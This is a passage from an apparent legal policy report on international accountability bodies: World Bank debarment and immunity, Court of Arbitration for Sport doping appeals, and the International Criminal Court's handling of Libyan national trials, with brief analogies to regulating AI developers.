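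The defendants argued that the Bank should have to show that it needed immunity in their case. The judges rejected this because the treaties contain no such condition. They reasoned that immunity prevents member states from harassing or interfering with an organisation that belongs to all of them. The Bank might stop sharing information with the police if doing so could waive its immunity.

The court added that the documents would not have been relevant anyway, because the question at that stage was what the police officer knew or should have known when he applied for the wiretaps. Errors in his application would matter only if he should have noticed them. The defendants won nine months later without the Bank's files, because the application was inadequate on its face.

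Another defendant might not be acquitted. The BCCLA, a civil liberties group that took part in the case, argued that the Bank's files could contain evidence of innocence, so the Bank should lose its immunity in some cases where its investigation leads to criminal charges. The law firm Steptoe proposed a narrower change that would have protected Bank officials who acted in good faith, but treated deliberately sharing information with a state as a waiver of immunity. This seems a sensible compromise, since the Bank chooses when to contact the police, but the wording of the treaties leaves little room for it.

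Courts elsewhere may grant international organisations less immunity. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a general American statute by default gives these organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover some commercial activities. An organisation's founding treaty can give it more. The Indian villagers who brought the case over a power plant financed by the World Bank Group still lost on appeal in 2021, because the conduct they complained of took place mainly in India.

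### Sanctions without an outside court

A debarred firm can't appeal to anyone outside the Bank. The Sanctions Board's decisions are final, except that the Board itself can reconsider them in rare cases, such as a clerical error or decisive new evidence. The Bank's immunity makes it very difficult to sue in a national court, and no court is known to have overturned one of its debarments. Athletes who accept a tribunal by contract can at least challenge its awards in a Swiss court on narrow grounds.

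Firms also complain that they and the Bank are on unequal terms. Angelique argued that the Bank's investigators had left out evidence in the firm's favour and could get evidence from national authorities that the firm could not. It asked the Board to restore "equality of arms", but the Board denied its request concerning the omitted evidence. The threat of a long suspension may also push a firm to settle a case it could have won, though it is hard to tell how often this happens.

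The Bank replies in part that debarment is meant to ensure that borrowers use its money as intended, and that national authorities decide criminal guilt. On this view, debarment resembles a customer's decision to stop dealing with a supplier, and a firm that dislikes the terms need not bid. The comparison is weaker for an engineering company that depends on public projects in poor countries and could lose access to five lenders at once.

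The Bank also points to the Board itself, whose members it appoints but does not employ. In articles the Bank lists, the Board's secretariat and members have argued that its diverse membership makes it credible and that its proceedings can be fair and fast. The Board sometimes rules against the investigators. In the year to June 2025, it cleared two firms and one individual of all allegations, and every new debarment came from a settlement or an uncontested case.

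Those decisions are good evidence that the Board is independent of the investigators. But a firm that thinks the Board itself was unfair still cannot appeal to anyone outside the Bank, so the complaint about outside review remains. The Bank could agree to arbitrate such complaints without giving up its immunity from national courts, by including a right to arbitration in the contracts that give it power over firms.

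## Doping appeals to the Court of Arbitration for Sport

In August 2007 Brazil's highest football tribunal acquitted the striker Ricardo Lucas, known as Dodô, of doping. Thirteen months later the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland, banned him for two years over the same urine sample. CAS's power over him came mainly from contracts, like the World Bank's power over the firms it debars. Unlike a debarred firm, Dodô could ask a state court to set the decision aside, and he did so but lost.

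### The contracts that bind an athlete

Most international sports follow the World Anti-Doping Code, which the World Anti-Doping Agency, a private foundation based in Montreal, first adopted in 2003. The Code's signatories include the International Olympic Committee (IOC), the international federations that run each sport, and national anti-doping organisations. Governments do not sign the Code but support it through a separate UNESCO convention.

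Athletes do not sign the Code. A professional footballer typically signs a contract with a club and registers with a national federation. That federation belongs to an international one, which has accepted the Code. Article 20 of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021*, in force until the end of 2026, requires international federations to make their national members bind every athlete to anti-doping rules as a condition of competing.

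The organisations have good reason to comply. A national federation that ignores the Code can lose funding, and under Article 12 its athletes can lose their places at future events. The IOC must make compliance a condition of recognising a federation. It may also accept bids to host the Olympics only from countries whose governments have joined the UNESCO convention.

Dodô was bound in much the same way, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2007/A/1370 FIFA v. STJD & CBF & Mr Ricardo Lucas Dodô* (2008). In January 2007 he signed an employment contract with the Rio club Botafogo, promising to respect the rules of the Brazilian football confederation, the CBF. He had also registered with the CBF, whose statutes required players to obey the statutes of FIFA, world football's governing body. FIFA's statutes allowed FIFA and the Agency to appeal to CAS against national doping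 decisions. A 1998 Brazilian law, the Lei Pelé, supported these contracts by requiring professional athletes to follow international sports rules as well as national ones.

### How the Agency appeals

Under Article 13.2, the Agency can appeal against an acquittal, a decision not to bring a case after an investigation, a decision to end a case for procedural reasons, or a ruling that an organisation had no authority to decide. If a national body keeps delaying, the Agency can set a reasonable deadline and, if the body misses it, appeal as if the body had found no violation.

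Appeals in cases about international-level athletes go straight to CAS. The athlete and the other party to the original case can appeal, as can the international federation, the athlete's national anti-doping organisation and the Agency. The IOC can also appeal if the decision might affect the Olympics. Rivals who would move up a place if the athlete lost a medal cannot appeal. Cases about other athletes go first to a national appeal body, and the Agency or the international federation can then take that body's decision to CAS. If nobody else has appealed, the Agency can skip any remaining national stages.

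The World Anti-Doping Agency has 21 days to appeal after the last day anyone else could have appealed or after it receives the complete file, whichever is later. A national body therefore cannot prevent an appeal against an acquittal by withholding the file.

CAS then hears the case from the beginning. Both sides can bring new evidence and arguments, and Article 13.1.2 forbids the arbitrators to defer to the body whose decision they are reviewing. According to the Code's official comment, the earlier proceedings carry no weight.

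Under Article 3.1 of the Code, an anti-doping organisation must prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the panel, which takes into account how serious the allegation is. This standard lies between the balance of probabilities, which the World Bank's Sanctions Board uses, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Code's comment compares it to the standard that most countries apply in cases of professional misconduct.

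The standard of proof often matters less than it seems, because Article 2.1 makes athletes responsible for any prohibited substance in their bodies, even if they were not negligent. If a second analysis confirms a positive test, the violation is normally established. An athlete who wants a shorter ban or no ban then usually has to prove the necessary facts on the balance of probabilities.

If CAS finds a violation, Article 15.1 makes its decision automatically binding on every signatory in every sport. A banned footballer cannot switch to competitive cycling, and a cycling federation does not reconsider the evidence. The athlete cannot appeal separately against another federation's application of the ban. Until CAS rules, though, the national decision normally stands, so an acquitted athlete can keep competing.

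A revised Code takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Agency's board approved it in Busan, South Korea, on 5 December 2025, according to Sport Integrity Australia. Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* calls it "an evolution rather than a revolution". Anyone appealing to CAS must already ensure that the Agency and the others entitled to appeal have notice of the appeal, and this rule becomes stricter. Under New Zealand's version of the new rules, in the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 13*, CAS can admit the appeal only if they have that notice. Some countries also need legislation to apply the new Code. Australia's became law on 26 October 2026, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards*.

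### Dodô's acquittal and ban

Dodô tested positive for fenproporex, a strong stimulant, after a league match on 14 June 2007. His club, Botafogo, then sent some of its players' caffeine capsules to a university laboratory in São Paulo, which found fenproporex in them. Dodô argued that a pharmacy had contaminated the capsules and that he had taken what the club's medical staff gave him.

A disciplinary commission found the player's explanation implausible, since no other Botafogo player had tested positive, and suspended him for 120 days. He appealed to the Superior Tribunal de Justiça Desportiva do Futebol (STJD), the highest tribunal in Brazilian football, which accepted his explanation on 2 August and acquitted him by five votes to three. FIFA and the Agency appealed to CAS in September.

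CAS first had to decide whether it could hear the case. The CBF argued that FIFA's statutes allowed appeals only against decisions of national federations, and that the STJD was a wholly independent judicial body. Dodô also denied that CAS had jurisdiction, citing an article of Brazil's constitution about sports tribunals and a national rule that made the STJD's decisions final.

The arbitrators accepted that the STJD decided cases independently, but they still considered it part of the CBF. They applied what they called the "stand-alone test", which asked whether the STJD could exist without the confederation. The CBF's statutes had created the STJD, and the CBF paid for it. The CBF, clubs, referees and players chose seven of the STJD's nine judges. The STJD's own president had written that it was "just one of the bodies of the CBF". The arbitrators compared the confederation to a state,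 which is responsible under international law for what its courts decide, however independent they are.

The STJD had compared itself to CAS, which is also independent of the sports bodies that finance it. The arbitrators rejected the comparison because CAS would still exist if the IOC or any federation disappeared. That is legally correct, but CAS would have little to do if federations stopped sending it cases. The comparison with states is more convincing. If a federation could avoid international review by making its tribunal independent, CAS could not check the fairest national systems.

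The finality rule did not help Dodô either. The arbitrators reasoned that it might prevent further appeals within Brazil, but that FIFA's statutes allowed appeals to CAS precisely against decisions that were final at national level. They also endorsed an earlier panel's warning about "the temptation to assist national competitors by over-indulgence", though they did not accuse the STJD of giving in to it.

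The two positive samples proved the violation, so Dodô had to show how the fenproporex had entered his body. The one-page laboratory report did not specify how many capsules contained the drug, or how much. Two of the three containers had reached the club only after the match. Dodô had supposedly used the third throughout May and June, yet he had tested negative on 6 May, 16 May and 30 June. Neither he nor the team doctor had mentioned caffeine on the forms they filled in at the positive test.

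The pharmacy's owner, testifying at the Agency's request, said that Botafogo had received 808 capsules over two years without any other positive test. The arbitrators also doubted that a producer would accidentally mix an expensive, tightly controlled drug into cheap caffeine. They had "no reason to think that the Player is a cheat", but thought it more likely that someone had deliberately given him a fenproporex capsule than that the caffeine was contaminated.

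The arbitrators would have banned Dodô even if they had believed him, because the CBF had publicly warned players about contaminated supplements and he admitted taking whatever the club gave him without asking what it was. Brazilian rules set a suspension of 120 to 360 days, but the arbitrators imposed FIFA's standard two years because the CBF's own statutes described FIFA's disciplinary rules as universal.

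CAS had refused to suspend Dodô while the case was pending, so he played for another club, Fluminense, in 2008. Partly because the proceedings had been slow, the arbitrators backdated the ban to December 2007 and deducted 28 days he had already served. The ban ended on 7 November 2009, about fourteen months after the award.

### Valieva and the Essendon players

CAS reached a similar result in the case of Kamila Valieva, a Russian figure skater who was 15 when she gave a positive sample in December 2021. She blamed contamination from her grandfather's heart medicine. A Russian anti-doping committee found that she had broken the rules but bore no fault, and cancelled only her result on the day of the test. The Agency, the International Skating Union and the Russian anti-doping agency all appealed. In January 2024 CAS banned her for four years from the date of the test, because she had not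 proved that the violation was unintentional. Russia lost the team gold medal from the 2022 Winter Olympics.

The standard of proof mattered more in the case of 34 current and former players of Essendon, an Australian rules football club, none of whom had tested positive. Australia's anti-doping authority used circumstantial evidence to argue that the club had injected them with a banned peptide in 2012. In March 2015 the league's anti-doping tribunal was not comfortably satisfied that this had happened. The World Anti-Doping Agency appealed to CAS, which applied the same standard and was comfortably satisfied. In January 2016 it banned all 34 players for two years, backdated to March 2015.

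The Russian committee and the Australian tribunal that gave first verdicts in these cases belonged to the anti-doping system, and the STJD belonged to Brazilian football. None was a state court, though one news report, Associated Press' *Soccer*, describes the STJD as "a Brazilian court". CAS acted much more like an appeal court within one system than like the Paris court that convicted Swiftair after a Spanish dismissal. These cases show that sport can correct its own national tribunals, but not what happens when a state-appointed judge disagrees.

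### Acquittals in state courts

The case of Michel Platini and Sepp Blatter does involve state judges, although it concerned a payment, not doping. In 2011 FIFA, under Blatter's presidency, paid Platini two million Swiss francs. Both men said this was overdue salary, agreed orally, for advisory work Platini had finished in 2002.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | Swiss prosecutors open a criminal case |
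| December 2015 | FIFA's ethics committee bans both men for eight years |
| February 2016 | FIFA's appeal committee reduces both bans to six years |
| May 2016 | CAS reduces Platini's ban to four years |
| December 2016 | CAS upholds Blatter's six-year ban |
| July 2022 | A Swiss federal court acquits both men |
| March 2025 | An appeals chamber acquits them again |

The bans had expired before the first acquittal, so nobody had to decide whether the verdict should end them. Blatter is still excluded from football, but under a separate ban over bonus payments.

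The results are also compatible. To convict, the criminal court had to be sure that the men had committed fraud or a related crime, and it had serious doubts because the oral agreement might have existed. CAS asked whether Platini had accepted an improper benefit under FIFA's ethics code. It was not convinced that the payment was salary, since no document from the time supported that claim and he was paid more than eight years after the work ended.

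CAS banned the Italian race walker Alex Schwazer for eight years in August 2016 after a second doping offence. In February 2021 a judge in Bolzano closed the criminal case against him, finding it highly credible that someone had tampered with his samples. The World Anti-Doping Agency rejected the finding, and the ban stayed in force until it expired in 2024. The judge could decide whether Schwazer had committed a crime in Italy, but had no authority over CAS or the international athletics federation.

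The introduction to the World Anti-Doping Code describes anti-doping rules as distinct from criminal and civil proceedings, and national legal standards for those proceedings are not supposed to limit them. A disciplinary body should still take a judge's findings about tampering seriously, because the reliability of the evidence matters under any standard of proof.

### Review in Switzerland and enforcement elsewhere

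CAS has its legal seat in Lausanne even when its arbitrators sit elsewhere, as they did at the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver. Appeals against its awards therefore go to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which can set aside an international award on five main grounds: the panel was improperly constituted, wrongly accepted or refused jurisdiction, went beyond the claims or failed to decide one, denied a party equal treatment or a proper hearing, or made an award incompatible with public policy. The court cannot set aside an award just because the panel made a mistake about the facts or a federation's rules.

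Dodô relied on the jurisdiction ground, arguing that FIFA and the Agency had no right to challenge a final decision of the STJD. The Swiss court rejected this argument on 9 January 2009, according to doping.nl. *CAS and Football (2012)* explains that the CAS award treated a general reference to FIFA's statutes in the CBF's rules as a valid arbitration clause. A player can therefore be bound to arbitrate by FIFA's statutes, which apply to him through his national federation's rules rather than directly through his contract.

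Athletes sometimes win in the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. An international swimming panel cleared the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang in January 2019 after a dispute over a blood test, but the World Anti-Doping Agency appealed to CAS, which banned him for eight years. In December 2020 the Swiss court annulled the award because the CAS panel's president had posted tweets that raised doubts about his impartiality. A new CAS panel then banned Sun for four years and three months. Awards are much harder to annul on public policy grounds. The court annulled one on those grounds in 2012 for the footballer Matuzalem, whom FIFA had threatened to ban indefinitely unless he paid his former club more than €11 million.

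Outside Switzerland, more than 170 states have agreed to recognise and enforce foreign arbitral awards, including those of CAS, under the New York Convention of 1958. A court can refuse if, for example, the arbitration agreement was invalid, a party had no chance to present its case, or enforcement would violate the country's public policy. It does not normally re-examine the merits. A winning party can therefore often collect money abroad more easily than a regulator can.

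A doping ban rarely needs to be enforced under the Convention, because event organisers refuse to let the athlete compete. The Convention matters more when an athlete sues in their home country and the federation asks the judge to treat the CAS award as final.

### Do athletes really consent?

This system rests on the idea that athletes have agreed to arbitration. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, disputed that for more than a decade. The International Skating Union banned her for two years in 2009 because of unusual blood values, although she had never tested positive for a banned substance. She blamed an inherited blood condition. CAS upheld the ban and the Swiss court let it stand, so she sued the federation for damages in Munich.

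In January 2015 the Munich appeal court refused to recognise the CAS award against the speed skater Claudia Pechstein. It reasoned that the skating federation had abused its monopoly over world championships by making her accept a tribunal whose arbitrators were chosen largely under the influence of sports bodies. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed that ruling in 2016. It agreed that she could not have competed without signing the arbitration agreement, but it considered CAS a genuine and sufficiently neutral tribunal and thought athletes also benefited from uniform enforcement of the doping rules.

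The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2018 that Pechstein had not freely accepted arbitration, because her only alternative was to give up her profession. CAS therefore had to offer the full guarantees of a fair trial. The judges found by five votes to two that CAS was independent enough, but ruled that it should have granted her request for a public hearing. Germany's Constitutional Court revived her lawsuit in 2022, and she and the federation settled in 2025.

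The case of the South African runner Caster Semenya raised the question of how closely a state court must check an award if the athlete had no real choice but to accept arbitration. World Athletics required her to lower her natural testosterone to compete in certain women's events. CAS upheld the rules in 2019, and the Swiss court dismissed her appeal in 2020. She could not bring a case against World Athletics in Strasbourg because it is not directly subject to the European Convention on Human Rights (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025), so she brought one against Switzerland.

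On 10 July 2025 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had denied Caster Semenya a fair hearing. PILA's *Grand Chamber Finds Switzerland Failed to Ensure Fair Hearing in Semenya Case* (2025) explains that CAS's jurisdiction was mandatory and exclusive, and that only the Swiss courts could review its award. The Swiss courts therefore owed her a rigorous review that reflected the seriousness of the personal rights at stake, but they interpreted public policy too narrowly to provide one. By 13 votes to 4, the Grand Chamber declared her privacy and discrimination complaints inadmissible because they did not fall within Switzerland's jurisdiction. It did not rule on whether the testosterone rules were lawful.

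Semenya had not broken a doping rule, so it is unclear how much the ruling will help athletes who have. A four-year doping ban can also end a career, which is a reason to examine it just as closely. But a dispute over whether a capsule was contaminated raises fewer questions about personal rights than a rule requiring a healthy athlete to change her hormone levels.

The EU's Court of Justice went further on 1 August 2025, in a case about the Belgian football club RFC Seraing. FIFA had fined the club and banned it from registering players for selling investors a share in its players' economic rights. CAS largely upheld the sanctions, and the Swiss court dismissed Seraing's appeal. When the club sued in Belgium, an appeal court treated the CAS award as res judicata.

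The Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow the award to be treated as final unless a court in a member state has first been able to check it against EU public policy, which includes the main competition and free-movement rules. The Court reasoned in part that FIFA had in effect imposed arbitration on the club. Swiss judges cannot provide that check because Switzerland is outside the EU and they cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice. National courts must also be able to grant interim measures, so a judge could in principle suspend a sanction while examining it.

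Some athletes had more choice than others about accepting arbitration. A skater who wants to enter a world championship has to accept the terms of the entry form. The Strasbourg court's 2018 judgment on Pechstein also covered the Romanian footballer Adrian Mutu, who owed Chelsea more than €17 million after testing positive for cocaine. The judges thought he could have negotiated a contract that sent disputes to ordinary courts.

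Supporters of compulsory arbitration argue that athletes accept these rules partly because their rivals must accept them too. If each athlete could choose a national court, a medal might depend on which country had the most lenient judges. This is a good reason to require arbitration, but athletes' agreement to it is still not voluntary.

European courts have increasingly accepted that athletes cannot refuse arbitration. They still allow it to be compulsory, but because the athlete has no choice, they require an independent tribunal and more thorough review by a state court. They could demand the same if a similar chain of contracts bound AI developers to arbitration. But more review also creates more opportunities for courts to disagree. After *Seraing*, a Belgian judge may refuse to give effect in Belgium to a CAS award that remains valid in Switzerland, and the federation would then have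 to choose between obeying the judge and treating all its members alike.

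## The International Criminal Court and trials held to shield the accused

The International Criminal Court (ICC) generally has to respect a national tribunal's verdict unless the trial was a sham, whereas the Court of Arbitration for Sport gives such verdicts no weight.

The ICC tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its powers come from the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty that about 120 states have joined. It can normally try a case only if the crime took place in a member state or the suspect is a national of one, but the UN Security Council can refer a situation in any other country. The Council did so for Libya in February 2011, during the government's violent crackdown on protesters. The ICC's two most detailed rulings on flawed national trials came from that referral.

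### Complementarity

The Rome Statute leaves the main responsibility for prosecuting the crimes it covers to states and makes the ICC "complementary" to their courts. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had primacy over national courts and could take cases from them.

Article 17 lists the cases that the ICC must refuse to hear:

- A state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting the case, unless it is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely.
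- A state has investigated and decided not to prosecute, unless it was unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely.
- A court has already tried the person for the same conduct, and Article 20(3) does not permit another trial.
- The case is not serious enough.

A prosecutor's decision to discontinue a case therefore falls under the second rule, and an acquittal falls under the third. If no state has acted on the case, the ICC can proceed without examining the reason.

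A state is unable to prosecute if, for example, its justice system has collapsed so far that it cannot get hold of the accused or the evidence. To decide whether a state is unwilling, the judges look for one of three signs: proceedings meant to shield the suspect, an unjustified delay inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice, or proceedings that are not independent or impartial and are also conducted in a way inconsistent with that intent.

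### The two exceptions in Article 20(3)

Article 20(3) is the ICC's version of the rule against double jeopardy. Its two exceptions closely follow the first and third signs of unwillingness. It has no exception for inability, so if an honest court acquits someone because it could not find a key witness, the ICC probably cannot try that person for the same conduct.

The first exception covers proceedings "for the purpose of shielding the person concerned from criminal responsibility". Governments rarely put such a purpose in writing, so the ICC's judges would usually have to infer it. They might do so if national prosecutors had evidence of a massacre but charged only a minor offence, or did not call their best witnesses.

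Incompetence in a national trial would not be enough to justify a second trial at the ICC. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafted an early version of the treaty in 1994, wanted to allow a second trial where the first was a "sham", but not because of "mere lapses or errors" by the prosecution. During the negotiations, someone suggested another exception for national sentences that were manifestly too light, but the final text does not contain one. It also omits the Commission's proposal to allow a second trial of someone a national court had tried only for an "ordinary crime". A national trial for murder can therefore prevent an ICC trial for crimes against humanity if both concern the same killings.

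The second exception applies if the national proceedings were not independent or impartial and were also inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice, so proof of a biased judge is not enough on its own. This exception may still be easier to prove than the first, because the evidence can be about how the trial was run and need not show that anyone planned to protect the accused.

Either way, the ICC starts from the position that a national court's decision is valid, and it needs compelling evidence to conclude otherwise.

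### Al-Senussi: left to Libya

Abdullah Al-Senussi was intelligence chief to Muammar Gaddafi, the dictator overthrown in Libya's 2011 uprising. The ICC wanted him over the crackdown on the uprising, but Libya had him in custody and asked to try him itself. The ICC's judges agreed in October 2013, and the Appeals Chamber unanimously upheld their decision on 24 July 2014, according to the International Criminal Court's *Al-Senussi case* (2014).

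Al-Senussi's lawyers expected Libya to execute him after an unfair trial, not to let him off. They complained that he had no lawyer in Libya and no contact with his family, that his alleged victims were guarding him, and that no Libyan judge could safely acquit him. Human Rights Watch warned in *Libya ICC judges reject Sanussi appeal* (2014) that the decision came "amid a near breakdown of Libya's judicial system".

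In International Criminal Court (2014), the Appeals Chamber accepted that denying a suspect a lawyer could sometimes help to show that a state was unwilling to prosecute genuinely. This suspect had no lawyer in Libya mainly because of the security situation, and Libya accepted that the trial could not start until he had one. His lawyers at the ICC argued that the lack of a lawyer had already damaged the case so badly that it would inevitably collapse. The judges replied that even this would not make Libya unable to prosecute him, because a genuine prosecution can end in an acquittal or stop when a fair trial is no longer possible.

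A Tripoli court sentenced Al-Senussi to death in July 2015. The ICC's prosecutor can ask the judges to reconsider if new facts undermine their decision, but is not known to have done so. The current status of the Libyan case against him is unclear.

### Should an unfair conviction count as well?

The main question in Al-Senussi's appeal was whether the ICC should step in when a national trial is unfair to the accused, as it can when a trial unfairly protects him. His lawyers had a reasonable argument from the text. Article 17 requires the judges to consider "principles of due process recognized by international law", and it refers to bringing a person "to justice", which a trial that ignores the defendant's basic rights arguably does not do. Article 21(3) also requires the ICC to interpret its law consistently with human rights. Some academics had reached the same conclusion as the defence.

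The judges read the provision more narrowly. They reasoned that it defines when a state is unwilling to prosecute, and that a state determined to convict someone is not unwilling in that sense. On the defence's reading, the ICC would "come close to becoming an international court of human rights" that judged entire national legal systems. The judges also noted that Italy had proposed during the negotiations that the ICC consider whether national proceedings fully respected the rights of the accused, but the states had not adopted this wording. They thought the matching words in Article 20(3) should have the same meaning, so the second exception there is also mainly about trials that unjustly benefit the accused.

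The judges did allow the ICC to take a case if violations of the suspect's rights are so egregious that the proceedings cannot provide "any genuine form of justice". They gave the example of a trial that is little more than "a predetermined prelude to an execution". They cited an article by Frédéric Mégret and Marika Samson, who argued that the ICC should tolerate flawed national trials but still ask whether anything recognisable as a trial took place.

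States created the court to end impunity, and the judges' reading fits that purpose. It may also encourage national trials, because few countries emerging from a civil war could meet the highest standards, and a strict test would take cases away from countries that were trying to prosecute them. But a biased court is no better at establishing the truth when it convicts than when it acquits, and a person it wrongly convicts may be executed.

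Human rights bodies, which are usually expected to deal with unfair convictions, were not much help in Libya. In 2016 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Libya had violated the rights of Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam in detention, but Libya had not complied with the court's earlier orders.

### Gaddafi: a conviction that was not final

The ICC issued an arrest warrant for Saif al-Islam Gaddafi in June 2011 for murder and persecution. A militia captured him that November. Libya also asked to try him itself, but the ICC refused in 2013, and the Appeals Chamber upheld the refusal in May 2014. Two months later, it let Libya try Al-Senussi. The judges saw the main difference between the two cases as the central authorities' inability to get Gaddafi from those holding him.

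A Tripoli court tried Saif al-Islam Gaddafi despite the ICC's case against him and sentenced him to death on 28 July 2015. According to his lawyers, he left prison in April 2016 under an amnesty. In June 2018 they argued that the ICC could no longer try him because Libya already had. Libya, which had earlier wanted to try him itself, now wanted the ICC to keep the case.

The Appeals Chamber ruled against Gaddafi on 9 March 2020. The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi* (2020) explains that a national verdict prevents an ICC trial only once it is final. The Tripoli court had described its verdict as given in his absence, and Libyan law required a new trial if he appeared or the authorities caught him. His lawyers replied that he had attended several hearings by video link. The judges saw no compelling reason to reject the Tripoli court's description.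 They noted that the verdict would not have been final anyway, because Libya's Court of Cassation must review every death sentence.

Article 20(3) does not expressly require a final verdict. The judges reasoned that they could not tell whether a state was shielding someone until its appeal courts had finished. A trial might be genuine and the appeal a sham, or an appeal court might correct a bad trial. The same reasoning applies to acquittals, so a government cannot block an ICC trial with a quick acquittal that is still open to appeal.

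Gaddafi's lawyers also argued that Libya's 2015 amnesty law had made his conviction final in practice. The judges found that the law excluded the crimes in question. It also seemed to require a pledge of repentance and a reasoned decision by a Libyan judicial authority, and there was no evidence of either. The Libyan government had repeatedly told the ICC that the law did not apply to him.

The lower chamber had found that amnesties for crimes against humanity are incompatible with human rights. The Appeals Chamber declined to settle this, saying that international law on the subject is "still in the developmental stage". Whether a valid amnesty could prevent an ICC trial is therefore uncertain.

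Gaddafi was shot dead in Libya on 3 February 2026, having never appeared in The Hague. Libya Security Monitor's *ICC Deputy Prosecutor briefs UNSC on Libya developments* (2026) reports that in May the ICC still could not formally close his case because it had no official death certificate. There is no sign that it has closed the case since.

The ICC had jurisdiction to judge Gaddafi but no police to arrest him. In *Gaddafi’s death, the last nail in an ICC coffin*, Luigi Prosperi of Utrecht University argues that the Security Council, having referred the situation to the court, should have pressed the Libyan authorities to hand him over. The ICC's first trial over Libya will instead be that of Khaled El-Hishri, an official at Tripoli's Mitiga prison. Kossaify (2026) reports in *15 years later, International Criminal Court is to open trial over torture* that it will open on 4 May 2027.

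### Has the ICC ever retried someone after an acquittal?

The ICC appears never to have retried anyone for conduct after a national court had finally acquitted them of it. It came closest with Simone Gbagbo, a former first lady of Côte d'Ivoire, whom it wanted for crimes against humanity during the violence that followed the country's 2010 election. Côte d'Ivoire refused to hand her over. In 2014 the ICC's judges ruled that they could hear her case, because the Ivorian authorities had not shown that they were investigating the same conduct.

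An Ivorian court acquitted Simone Gbagbo of crimes against humanity in March 2017, but the ICC's warrant remained in force. The country's Supreme Court overturned the acquittal in 2018, and the president granted her an amnesty soon afterwards. In 2021 the ICC's judges ended the warrant because the prosecutor no longer considered the evidence strong enough, so they did not have to decide whether the Ivorian trial was genuine.

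Nobody knows how much evidence the ICC would require to set aside an acquittal as a sham. Al-Senussi's case concerned a trial that had not yet begun, and Gaddafi's concerned a conviction. The Appeals Chamber's statements about sham acquittals are a good guide to how it would approach one, but it has not yet applied them.

### Why the ICC cannot try a company

Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits the ICC to trying "natural persons", meaning human beings. France proposed including companies at the 1998 Rome conference, but the negotiators could not agree in time, partly because many countries' laws did not recognise corporate crimes.

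An executive can still be personally liable, for instance for helping an army commit war crimes. Article 25 generally requires that someone who assists a crime does so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, which is hard to prove against a supplier who mainly wanted to make money. Releasing an unsafe AI model is not one of the ICC's four crimes, so a frontier developer's staff would be at risk only if they took part in one of those crimes, such as by knowingly helping a government use a model to select civilians for attack.

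In June 2014, the African Union adopted the Malabo Protocol, which would give a planned African Court of Justice and Human and Peoples' Rights a criminal chamber with wider powers than the International Criminal Court. The chamber could try companies as well as people. It would cover 14 crimes, including corruption, money laundering, trafficking in hazardous waste and the illicit exploitation of natural resources.

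Article 46C of the Protocol also addresses a common difficulty in prosecuting large companies: no single employee may have known enough to be guilty. Under it, prosecutors could prove a company's intention by showing that the act was its policy, and its knowledge by combining what different employees knew. A similar rule would suit AI developers, because one team may know about a dangerous capability and another may decide to release the model. But the Protocol contains no offence specific to AI.

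Fifteen states must ratify the Malabo Protocol before it takes effect, and more than twelve years after its adoption, apparently only Angola has done so. Critics particularly object to its immunity for serving heads of state and senior officials. The protocol's chamber would leave cases to national courts that are willing and able to prosecute, much as the ICC does.

### American sanctions on the Court

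The United States has not joined the ICC and rejects its claim to judge Americans, or nationals of allies such as Israel, without their governments' consent. The ICC says it can try anyone who commits a crime listed in its statute on a member state's territory, just as that state could.

In February 2025 President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Africanews' *ICC makes progress in investigating alleged war crimes in Libya* (2025) reports that the sanctions kept Khan from appearing before the Security Council that May to discuss Libya.

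The United States later added several judges to its sanctions list. Two of them, Solomy Balungi Bossa and Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, had ruled on Gaddafi's appeal in March 2020, but the United States sanctioned them for a different decision that same week, which allowed an investigation into alleged crimes in Afghanistan, including by American personnel. By the end of 2025 it had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors.

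The United States objects mainly to ICC cases against its own citizens and allies. But it voted to refer Libya to the ICC in 2011, and at the Security Council's meeting in May 2026 it criticised the politicisation of Libya's courts.

The sanctions freeze any property the officials have in the United States and generally forbid American people and companies to provide them with services. This is a serious problem for the ICC, which relies on American banks and software. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the ICC. Later that year the ICC decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

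## Acting through states: the UN sanctions list and the European Court of Human Rights

Many international bodies have no power over companies, so they have to act on states. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints only against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, which is why Semenya sued Switzerland and not World Athletics. The UN Security Council can order every member state to freeze a company's assets, but national authorities have to carry out the order. The Council of Europe's AI convention also binds states rather than developers.

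A national decision in someone's favour may not settle the matter internationally. The European Court of Human Rights can rule against a state because that state's courts ruled for a company, and a person can stay on a UN sanctions list after prosecutors have dropped the case.

### Caroline von Hannover and the German magazines

Caroline von Hannover, the eldest daughter of Prince Rainier III of Monaco, spent much of the 1990s trying to stop magazines from publishing photographs of her private life. Between 1993 and 1997 three German magazines showed her shopping, cycling, skiing and tripping at a beach club. She represented her family at events such as the Red Cross Ball but held no public office.

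The European Court of Human Rights' *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004) describes Princess Caroline of Monaco's lawsuits over magazine photographs of her. A Hamburg court first banned Burda, which published two of the magazines, from distributing the pictures in France, because French law applied there. It allowed distribution in Germany, where the law treated her as a figure of contemporary society "par excellence", meaning someone who interests the public in general and not only because of one event. The Hamburg judges thought such a person's right to privacy stopped at her front door. An appeal court then lifted the ban in France.

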